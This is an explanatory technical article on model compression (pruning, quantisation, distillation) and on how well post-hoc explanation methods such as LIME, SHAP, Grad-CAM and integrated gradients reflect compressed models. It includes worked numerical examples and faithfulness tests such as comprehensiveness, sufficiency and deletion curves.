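# Explaining compressed AI models and testing whether the explanations are faithful

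## Compression, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

Model compression makes a trained AI model smaller, faster or cheaper to run while losing as little accuracy as possible. Explainable AI is a separate field that develops methods for explaining why a model produced a particular output. An organisation needs both when it uses a compressed model and has to explain the model's decisions to a doctor, a loan applicant or a regulator. The original model is the full-size, full-precision model before compression, and the compressed model is the smaller or lower-precision version. The deployed model is whichever version makes the decisions in use, usually the compressed one.

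### What a trained network computes

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which compute their outputs through many steps of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, codes for words or values from a loan application. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

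The last layer gives an output score for each possible answer, say 0.92 for pneumonia and 0.08 for no pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Many explanation methods, and many tests of them, track this score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as a number that rises with the model's support for the output being explained. In a classifier, it is the probability of the class the model picked, or the raw value that probability is computed from, and the class stays fixed when someone alters the input. So if blanking out part of the lung lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.92 to 0.40, the score is 0.40, even though the model's answer has changed to no pneumonia.

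### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute little to its output. In the simplest version, an engineer sets the smallest individual weights to zero. This scatters zeros through the network without changing its shape, so it runs faster only if the hardware and software can skip the zeros. Engineers therefore often remove whole units or layers.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral AI pruned Mistral Small 3.1, its language model with 24 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The engineers ran a large batch of data through the model, averaged the absolute size of the activations inside each layer's processing block, and kept the units with the largest averages. They chose which layers to keep by comparing the size of each layer's output with the size of its input. They pruned repeatedly, training the model further after each cut, to produce models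 with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters.

Compression can also remove larger blocks of a model. A mixture-of-experts model splits its layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) reports cutting the experts in each layer from 256 to 128 with no change in accuracy on the test tasks.

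### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps the weights but stores them less precisely. A weight normally takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory. Quantisation rounds it to one of a few evenly spaced levels:

rounded weight = s × round(w / s), where s = (largest absolute weight) / (largest level)

Suppose the weights 0.70, 0.31, −0.04 and −0.52 are stored in a 4-bit format whose levels are the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scale s is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by s gives 7, 3.1, −0.4 and −5.2, which round to 7, 3, 0 and −5. Multiplying back gives 0.70, 0.30, 0 and −0.50. The file holds only the four integers and s. Rounding moves no weight by more than half of s, or 0.05 here. With 8 bits, the levels run from −127 to 127 and the largest possible error falls to about 0.003.

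Small weights fare worst in relative terms, and the −0.04 has vanished altogether. One unusually large weight also does damage to its neighbours, because it stretches s for all of them. Practical formats limit this by giving each small group of weights its own s. (Some 4-bit formats use unevenly spaced levels, but the idea is the same.)

Post-training quantisation rounds the numbers in a finished model, using a small sample of data to help choose the settings. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. This takes more computation but usually keeps accuracy closer to the original model's.

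### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. For each training input the teacher produces a full list of probabilities, and training pushes the student's list towards it. A common measure of the distance between the lists is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y, q(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over all answers. The distance is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. A teacher's output of 0.80 pneumonia, 0.15 fluid and 0.05 clear carries more information than the label "pneumonia" alone, because it includes the probability of each wrong answer.

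The formula contains only outputs, so no term rewards the student for reaching an answer the way the teacher does. The student also has its own weights and often a different design. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) therefore argues that findings about the explanations of pruned models do not automatically apply to distilled ones.

In practice, developers combine techniques such as pruning and distillation. Each Ministral 3 model began as a pruned network and then trained on the outputs of Mistral Small 3.1. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes the same cycle on a larger scale, with cuts to 128, 59 and then 24 billion parameters. Distillation used a trillion tokens (fragments of words) after the first cut and 200 billion after each later cut.

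Compression of this kind can change a model's abilities unevenly. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral base model scored 79.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, against 81.0 for its parent, but 67.6 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, against the parent's 55.8. A single accuracy figure would not show these differences, and an explanation of the parent may no longer fit the compressed model.

### Why developers compress models, and how often

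Models are usually compressed to save memory, run faster and cut costs. In Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), quantisation shrinks the 31-billion-parameter model from 64 to 19.2 gigabytes and the smallest model from 4.6 to 0.8 gigabytes, a size that suits a phone.

*Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (Nguyen and Hy, 2026) gives further reasons for hospitals to use compressed models. Privacy rules discourage sending scans to a remote server, with good reason, since researchers have re-identified people from MRI scans with up to 83% accuracy by reconstructing their faces. Robot-assisted surgery and bedside ultrasound cannot tolerate delays of even a few hundred milliseconds. Many rural hospitals have no high-end graphics processors. A model small enough to run on the local machine avoids these problems.

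Quantisation has the clearest evidence of widespread use. By 2026, 4-bit weights were standard for deployed language models, and some developers were shipping them as the main release. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and a 2026 release from DeepSeek, which all store their experts' weights in 4 bits and keep more sensitive parts at higher precision.

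Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most-downloaded models, quantised ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025, up to August. Distillation did not grow in the same way. These figures probably understate the use of compression, because they exclude models that people download at full precision and quantise privately, and all models behind companies' own services.

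In the same data, groups that repackage other developers' models, often by quantising them, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. The people who compressed a model therefore often did not train or test it.

### Post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a method, or the model itself, produces after training. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are widely used attribution methods. A language model can also explain its output in words, which is called a self-explanation.

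Some models need no post-hoc explanation because a person can read them directly. A hospital's scoring system might give two points for age over 65 and one for a previous fall, and refer patients who score three. The whole model is a sum that anyone can redo on paper. Short decision trees are just as readable. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), such models often lose some accuracy, and people have long disagreed about whether readability is worth that loss. A network with billions of weights can't be read this way, so explaining its output requires a post-hoc method.

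### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation produced outside a model's own computation can misdescribe that computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output). Earlier work had often conflated the two.

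A text generator trained on explanations people have written can give plausible explanations that are not faithful to the model being explained. Suppose a lending model refuses an application because of the postcode, and a separate generator, trained on the notes of human loan officers, writes that the applicant's debts are high relative to income. This may be true of the applicant, but it is not why the model refused the application. The generator learned what loan officers tend to write, and nothing in its training connected its text to the factors that affected the lending model's score.

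A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives such an explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it describes how the model actually reached that prediction.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not already know how the model works. Checking whether the explanation helps users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones signal a correct answer, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

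Studies need to measure whether an explanation is faithful separately from how trustworthy or coherent people find it. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had 48 people rate the self-explanations of quantised and full-precision models for trustworthiness and coherence, and used automatic tests rather than human ratings to measure faithfulness.

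Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for the task at hand. They also want researchers to test models described as "inherently interpretable" just as strictly, because that description is also a claim that needs evidence.

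The definition still does not settle what counts as accurate. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Faithful to which model?

Compressing a model produces a second model, so its explanations can be compared with the original's as well as tested for faithfulness. Faithfulness, in the sense that matters for a decision, is how well an explanation reflects the deployed model. Explanation preservation is how similar the compressed model's explanations are to the original's. Preservation can drop without faithfulness dropping, as a small example shows, but studies of compression often treat a drop in the first as a drop in the second.

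A hypothetical lender's model multiplies three inputs by three weights, adds the results and approves any score above 0.5. The lender quantises the model to only three levels, −1, 0 and 1, so that s = 0.90. One applicant has an income of 2 (in some convenient unit), five years in the same job and one missed payment.

| Input | Value | Original weight | Contribution | Compressed weight | Contribution |
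|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Years in job | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score | | | 2.00 | | 0.90 |

Both models approve the applicant. In a model this simple, the contributions explain the score exactly because they add up to it. In the compressed model, income helped, the missed payment hurt and job tenure had no effect. That explanation is perfectly faithful to the compressed model, which is the one deployed, but it poorly matches the explanation for the original model, where tenure helped the applicant most.

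Now suppose the lender still has the original model on a server and attaches its explanations to the compressed model's decisions. The explanation is perfectly preserved but false, because it credits the applicant's five steady years, which the deployed model ignores. The error matters for a low earner with an income of 0.5, five years in the job and no missed payments. The original would approve this applicant with a score of 1.85, but the compressed model refuses them with a score of 0.45.

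Compression can also change the explanations of real networks' predictions. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five image classifiers and compared their heatmaps before and after. For one of them, EfficientNet-B0, the correlation with the original's LIME heatmaps was only 0.23 for the 8-bit version and 0.11 for the 4-bit version, where 1 would be a perfect match.

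They then tested faithfulness by removing and restoring the regions each heatmap ranked highest and measuring how the score changed. On their combined measure, where higher is better, the original's heatmaps got 0.156, the 8-bit version's 0.179 and the 4-bit version's 0.141. So although the explanations had changed almost completely, they described their own model about as well as before. All three results were low compared with the 0.425 that LIME reached on the same measure for VGG19, another of the originals.

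The habit of treating a changed explanation as unfaithful comes from the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption and trace many tests of faithfulness to it. If it holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be wrong about at least one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field relies on the assumption, but they do not defend it.

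The lender's two models show how little the assumption supports in practice. They agree on the first applicant for different reasons, so their explanations differ and both are correct. The assumption strictly covers all possible inputs, including the low earner, who would reveal the difference between the models. But a test set may contain few such people or none, and high agreement on a test set is the usual evidence that compression has done no harm.

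The relevant question depends on who is asking. An auditor of live decisions needs explanations faithful to the deployed model, because that model made the decisions. So do a US lender that refuses credit and must by law send the applicant the principal reasons, and a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

A team that validated the original model wants to know whether its validation still holds after compression. It may have spent months confirming that a pneumonia detector responds to the lungs and not to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the film. *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) states that the compressed pneumonia model should highlight the same suspicious regions as the full one.

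A poor match gives such a team a reason to repeat the validation on the compressed model, which may rely on different but sound evidence. A good match is reassuring only if the explanations of both models are faithful and the original relied on sound evidence. If the original relied on the stamp, a compressed model that perfectly preserves this behavior will have the same fault in every hospital that installs it.

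Measuring preservation requires running both the original and the compressed model on the same inputs, so someone who has only a quantised file from a third party cannot do it. They can still test faithfulness, which requires only the deployed model.

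## Computing an explanation of a compressed model

Whether an explanation method works on a compressed model depends on the access it needs. Some methods only need to run the model and read its score. Others also need its internal activations or its gradients. Gradients measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input, and quantisation can make them useless.

A model with three weights can show what the methods compute. It multiplies features A, B and C by 0.62, −0.33 and 0.08, adds the results and gives a positive decision if the score is above zero. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 0.37. Rounding the weights to 3 bits (levels −3 to 3, so s = 0.62/3) changes them to 0.62, −0.413 and 0, which lowers the score to 0.207.

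The decision stays positive, but C's contribution of 0.08 has disappeared and B counts more heavily against it. Because this model only adds up its inputs' contributions, every attribution method that divides the score among the inputs, with an all-zero input as the baseline, gives the same result. On a real network the methods give different results because each defines a contribution differently.

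### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score f changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software runs the network forward to get the score, then works back through the layers with the chain rule. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all inputs, even for the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

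The gradients of a linear model are its weights. People who use linear models routinely multiply each weight by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the natural equivalent for a deep network:

contribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient describes the model only near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the score, even though it is the only feature and produced the whole score.

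Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the distance travelled:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the path from 0 to 2 in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. If the function is continuous, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass.

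The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a contribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where healthy lung looks dark. Text needs a further step because a language model receives words as index numbers, which have no meaningful gradient. The *FAQ* for Captum, a widely used explanation library, recommends computing a contribution for each number in a token's embedding (the list of numbers that the model looks up for that token) and adding these up.

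### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Their layers produce feature maps, grids of activations that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map Aₖ in the last convolutional layer, averages it over all positions to get that map's importance αₖ, and adds up the weighted maps:

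heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ)

Grad-CAM requires access to gradients and internal activations, but not changes to the network or retraining. It takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The heatmap shows which regions contain patterns that raise the class score, and the max(0, …) discards evidence against the class. The heatmap is coarse because it has the resolution of the last feature maps. In MobileNetV3-Small, a network designed for phones, these are 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224 image, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

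An older method called CAM applies only to networks that average each final map and feed the averages to one linear layer. The importance of each map is its weight in that layer, which anyone with the model file can read. *Grad-CAM* (2016) derives its method as a generalisation of CAM. CAM is often more useful for compressed models because it needs only a forward pass and no gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

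Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this until it reaches the input. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, each unit j that feeds it gets a share in proportion to its activation aⱼ times the connecting weight wⱼₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) ] × Rₖ

The small number ε prevents division by values close to zero. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that LRP takes about one forward and one backward pass. LRP needs access to all the weights and activations, but this rule contains no derivative of the rounding step, so an engineer who can read a quantised model's internal values can apply the rule to them directly.

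LRP scores also depend on how the network is implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different LRP scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP do not have this problem. The problem matters for compressed models because compression tools rewrite networks. For example, PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework, can merge a convolution, a normalisation step and an activation function into one operation before quantising them. An LRP explanation may therefore change during conversion even if the outputs do not.

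### LIME

LIME treats the model as a black box. It divides the input into pieces, such as words or image regions, and makes many copies with random pieces switched off. It runs the model on every copy and then fits a linear model to the scores, by choosing the coefficients b that minimise

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − b₀ − Σ bᵢzᵢ )²

The outer sum runs over the altered copies z. In each copy, zᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input. The coefficients are the explanation. They describe the model as behaving roughly like a simple sum of the pieces near this input, and a poor fit is a sign that it does not.

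LIME only needs to query the model, but it typically does so hundreds or thousands of times. It queries the model on randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same model can give different coefficients. Anyone comparing an original model with its compressed version should give both the same copies. Otherwise, some of the difference between their explanations will come from the sampling.

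### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. SHAP is a family of methods that apply them to features. A feature's value is the average change in the score when that feature joins the ones already present, taken over every order in which the features could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. Shapley values can differ from integrated gradients even for a simple function such as min(x₁, x₂). With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it alone limits the result. Shapley values give each input half the credit because neither can raise the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring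 one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

A network can't run with a feature missing, so an explanation method that removes a feature has to put something in its place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the main options. Interventional values replace the missing features with a baseline or with values from other examples, regardless of the remaining features. Conditional values average over the examples that match the remaining features. The two agree only when the features are statistically independent.

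This choice can affect whether an explanation reveals what compression did. The compressed three-weight model ignores C, so interventional values give C exactly zero. But if C tends to be high when A is high, knowing C changes the expected score, and conditional values can attribute some of that change to C. Interventional values are safer for finding out whether the deployed model uses a feature, though they may test the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in practice.

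Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's score for every possible set of features. There are 8 such sets for three features and more than a million for 20. Sampling random orders of the features takes less computation, about one model run per feature for each order, but a single order over the pixels of a 100 × 100 image still takes 10,000 runs. Grouping pixels into patches greatly reduces the number of runs but makes the explanation coarser.

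Each run of a large model also takes a lot of compute. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports an average of 22 minutes for one SHAP explanation of a fine-tuned language model that predicts court outcomes. At that speed, SHAP is practical for only a handful of cases. Decision trees are an exception, because TreeSHAP uses their structure to compute SHAP values efficiently.

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Comparing the original model's Grad-CAM heatmap with the compressed model's SHAP scores would therefore reveal almost nothing about the effects of compression. The method, baseline and other settings have to be the same for both models.

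### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is an altered input that gets a different decision, usually the one closest to the real input:

minimise distance(x, x′) such that decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

A counterfactual explanation describes only one change that would have altered the decision, and does not divide the score among the features. A search can find such a change using only queries to the model, although gradients make it faster. The table shows how compression affects the answers for the three-weight model when one feature changes and the other two stay at 1.

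| Feature | Contribution, original | Contribution, compressed | Decision changes, original | Decision changes, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.62 | below 0.40 | below 0.67 |
| B | −0.33 | −0.413 | above 2.12 | above 1.50 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | below −3.63 | never |

A's contribution is the same in both models, but its threshold has changed a lot. If the advice comes from the original model, someone may believe that A can safely fall to 0.5, when the deployed model would have changed its decision by that point. A single run of the deployed model shows whether a counterfactual changes the decision, so a team can search for counterfactuals on any convenient copy and confirm the result on the device.

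### What rounding does to gradients

If an engineer rounds only the weights, gradients can still explain the model. The rounding happens once, before any input arrives, so the score is as smooth a function of the input as before. The compressed three-weight model has gradients of 0.62, −0.413 and 0, which describe the deployed model exactly.

Much of the research on explaining quantised models deals with the easier case, in which only the weights are rounded. Rabbi and colleagues rounded only the weights, although they call their procedure static quantisation, PyTorch's term for rounding both weights and activations. Chung, Kim and Choi also describe quantisation as rounding a model's parameters in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*. They ran Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP on 4-bit image models and found that the heatmaps differed from those of the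 original models. Neither study settles how gradient methods behave on a device that also rounds activations.

A model that rounds its activations does so for every input, so the rounded values change in steps rather than smoothly as the input changes. Suppose the three-weight model also rounds its score to the nearest 0.2, so that 0.207 becomes 0.2. Raising A from 1 to 1.05 increases the unrounded score to 0.238, which still rounds to 0.2. Small changes to B and C have no effect either. All three gradients are therefore zero, although the model depends on A and B.

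Integrated gradients also fail here. The gradient is zero everywhere along the path except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so every contribution is zero even though the score rises from 0 to 0.2. Completeness no longer holds because a staircase function is not continuous. Methods that make large changes to the input still work. Switching A off lowers the score from 0.2 to −0.4, and the Shapley values are 0.6, −0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.2.

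Deployment software usually doesn't provide gradients. PyTorch's *Quantization* documentation states that quantised operations support only the forward pass. This includes dynamic quantisation, which stores activations at full precision but rounds them for each calculation. According to *ModelObfuscator* (2023), TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones and small boards, had no interface for reading gradients or intermediate outputs.

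A user on Google's developer forum ran into this limit in the thread *Applying Grad-Cam to a model that was converted to Tensorflow Lite*. Grad-CAM had worked on the original model, but the user could not get gradients from the file converted to run on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. One reply recommended computing the heatmap on the original model. Another pointed out that the device could compute gradients if a developer built that calculation into the exported file. The first option is much easier, but it explains the original model rather than the converted one that runs on the device.

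### Smooth stand-ins and unquantised copies

Training has the same problem with zero gradients, which researchers solved with the straight-through estimator. The forward pass rounds as usual, but the backward pass uses 1 instead of 0 as the derivative of rounding, as if rounding changed nothing. *PARQ* (2025) describes this for rounded weights, and it works the same way for activations. In the three-weight example, it gives sensible values of 0.62, −0.413 and 0.

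The gradient computed with a straight-through estimator is harder to interpret in deeper networks. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that it is generally not the gradient of any function. They also prove, for a small two-layer network, that with a well-chosen estimator this gradient points in a useful direction for training when averaged over the data. That is a good reason to use the estimator for training, but a result about the average doesn't guarantee a correct explanation for any single input.

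Developers can also choose between different stand-ins. Some use a derivative of 1 everywhere, while others set it to zero outside the range that the rounded values can cover. Binary networks, which reduce weights or activations to two values, need an even rougher stand-in. *Resource-Efficient Speech Quality Prediction through Quantization Aware Training and Binary Activation Maps* (2024) replaces the derivative of a hard on/off step with 1/(β|x| + 1)², where the developer chooses the steepness β. Two people who pick different values of β could get different heatmaps from the same deployed model, so a report of such an explanation should name the stand-in.

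The alternative is to explain a copy that does have gradients, and copies differ in how close they are to the deployed model:

- A fake-quantised copy calculates in ordinary floating-point numbers but rounds the weights and activations wherever the deployed model would. It is the closest copy, but it still needs a stand-in for the backward pass.
- A copy with rounded weights and unrounded activations has true gradients. It reflects the loss of feature C, but not the effects of rounding activations.
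- Quantisation-aware training also keeps a set of unrounded weights while it runs. As *On Resource-Efficient Bayesian Network Classifiers and Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains, the deployed model discards them and predicts with the rounded ones, so an explanation based on them describes a model that nobody uses.
- The original model is the easiest to explain and can be the furthest from the deployed one. It would still credit C with 0.08.

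Before relying on any copy, a team should run it and the deployed model on the same real inputs and compare the scores. A mismatch shows that the two compute different things, but a match is weaker evidence that they compute the same thing, as with the lender's two models.

This problem affects Grad-CAM less than it affects input gradients. Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, so it crosses only the rounding steps after that layer. Plain CAM crosses none and uses the deployed model's rounded activations.

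### Pruned and distilled models

A pruned or distilled network at full precision is an ordinary network, so every explanation method that suits its design works on it without these difficulties. Each run also usually takes less compute than on the original network.

Pruning can also be part of an explanation method. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2019) introduced PruneGrad, which prunes the network separately for each input. It multiplies each unit's activation by its gradient to estimate how much the score would change without that unit. It then removes the units with the smallest estimates and computes the input gradient of the remaining network. The procedure takes two backward passes.

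In ResNet-50, a common image network, roughly half of the units could be removed without changing the output. Khakzar and colleagues allowed the output to change by 15% on average, which let them remove about 70%. The resulting heatmaps were less noisy and showed the objects more clearly. But the gradients come from the pruned network, and Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that these gradients do not show how sensitive the original network is to small changes. Pruning more than about 80% of the units also removed units that mattered to the prediction.

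Other researchers use attributions to guide compression. Chung and colleagues cite several projects that use LRP to find the least relevant units and compress those the most.

### Where to run the explanation

Running the explanation on the device guarantees that it queries the right model and keeps the data private, but every query takes time and energy. If one prediction takes 50 milliseconds, a LIME explanation that uses 1,000 altered copies of the input takes 50 seconds. This may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but it is too slow for explaining every frame of a video.

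Moderately capable devices can compute explanations for small models. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a Raspberry Pi 4 that forecasts temperatures for refrigerated goods and explains the forecasts with SHAP. Prediction and explanation together took just over 200 milliseconds, which is easily fast enough for forecasting storage temperatures. SHAP raised average processor use only from 1.89% to 2.42%.

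Microcontrollers, the chips in sensors and appliances, have far less memory. *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) reports that their working memory is under 256 kilobytes and that training needs 6.9 times as much memory as inference, mainly to store activations. Computing an explanation takes less memory than training because it doesn't update weights, but a backward pass still has to keep intermediate results that inference can discard.

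In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) calculated that a larger microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory would have 184 kilobytes left for explanations after accounting for the system and a skin-lesion classifier. They classed Grad-CAM as suitable only for a separate computer, while plain CAM and simplified versions of it fitted on the chip. On their test machine, simplifying the heatmap added at most about 0.2 milliseconds to the roughly 43 milliseconds that a batch of 16 images took. These are estimates from a hardware profile, and nobody has yet confirmed them on a physical chip.

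Running a copy of the deployed model on a server is often the best compromise, because a server can process many altered inputs in one batch, which makes thousands of queries practical. The copy should be the same compressed file, with the same input processing and, if possible, the same software for running it. The device also has to record the exact input and model version, or the explanation may describe a slightly different case.

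Sending data also takes time. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) models the overhead of an explanation as a weighted sum of computing time and communication time. Pavel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Onboard Optimization and Learning*, report delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds for cloud predictions over slow connections, while some road-safety systems must respond within 10 to 100 milliseconds. Such delays rule out making those systems' decisions in the cloud, but an explanation for an investigator can arrive minutes later. Privacy is the harder problem, because the input has to leave the device. A hospital can avoid that problem by keeping the server on its own premises.

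Explaining the original model on a server takes at least as much compute per query as explaining the compressed one, and often more because the original is larger. But it works with every tool, and the team probably has the code already. It is therefore useful for developing an explanation method or generating possible counterfactuals, but not for explaining a real decision.

| Kind of compressed model | Methods that work on the deployed model | Methods that need a stand-in or a copy |
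|---|---|---|
| Pruned or distilled network at full precision | All; Grad-CAM only for convolutional networks | None |
| Only the weights rounded, including many 4-bit language models | All, if the software allows gradients; for text, gradients go to the embeddings | None, but a gradient copy must contain the rounded weights |
| Weights and activations rounded | LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search; LRP and plain CAM if internal values are readable | Input gradients, integrated gradients and usually Grad-CAM |
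| Binary network | LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search | All gradient methods, with results that depend on the chosen stand-in |
| Exported file that returns only outputs | LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search | Gradients, Grad-CAM, CAM and LRP |
| Decision trees distilled from a network | TreeSHAP, LIME and counterfactual search | Gradients are no use, because a tree's output is also a staircase |
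| Network on a microcontroller | Plain CAM, if the network's design allows it | Most other methods, on a server copy of the same file |

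## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the input

If an explanation names the features a decision depended on, removing those features should change the model's score. Most faithfulness tests use this idea. These tests only require running the model on altered inputs and reading its score, so they work on almost any compressed model, even an exported file that returns only outputs.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

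DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests for explanations of text classifiers. Both start from a rationale R, the set of words that the explanation names as important:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that the prediction depended on should lower f. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those words should leave f almost unchanged. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the supposedly important words raised f.

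Suppose a model gives the film review "great, never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The review's words are "great" (a), "never" (b) and "dull" (c). One explanation highlights word a, and another highlights word b.

| Explanation | Score with only this word | Score without this word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, "great" | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| b, "never" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

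In the review "great, never dull", "great" is the better explanation by sufficiency and "never" is the better one by comprehensiveness, and neither result is a mistake. "Great" is enough for a positive answer, while "never" means little by itself. But removing "great" leaves "never dull", which is also positive, whereas removing "never" leaves "great, dull".

An attribution scores every word, so the tester has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words count as the rationale. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words that people had marked as evidence. They also averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which avoids relying on a single cut-off.

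Scores like these mean little without a comparison, so they ran the same tests on random word scores, averaged over 10 runs. For a film-review classifier built on BERT, an early language model, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.093 against 0.330. On a dataset of short sentence pairs, they also tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word affects a language model's processing of the others. The attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

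### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed a similar pair of tests for images. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A small area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

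The film review shows how deletion and insertion can disagree. Suppose the model also gives 0.70 to "great, never", 0.05 to "dull" and 0.50 to an empty review. Deleting "never", then "great", then "dull" gives scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.50, with an area of 0.35. Deleting "great" first gives an area of 0.52, so the ranking with "never" on top does better on deletion, where a lower area is better. The ranking with "great" on top does better on insertion, where a higher area is better, with 0.75 against 0.60.

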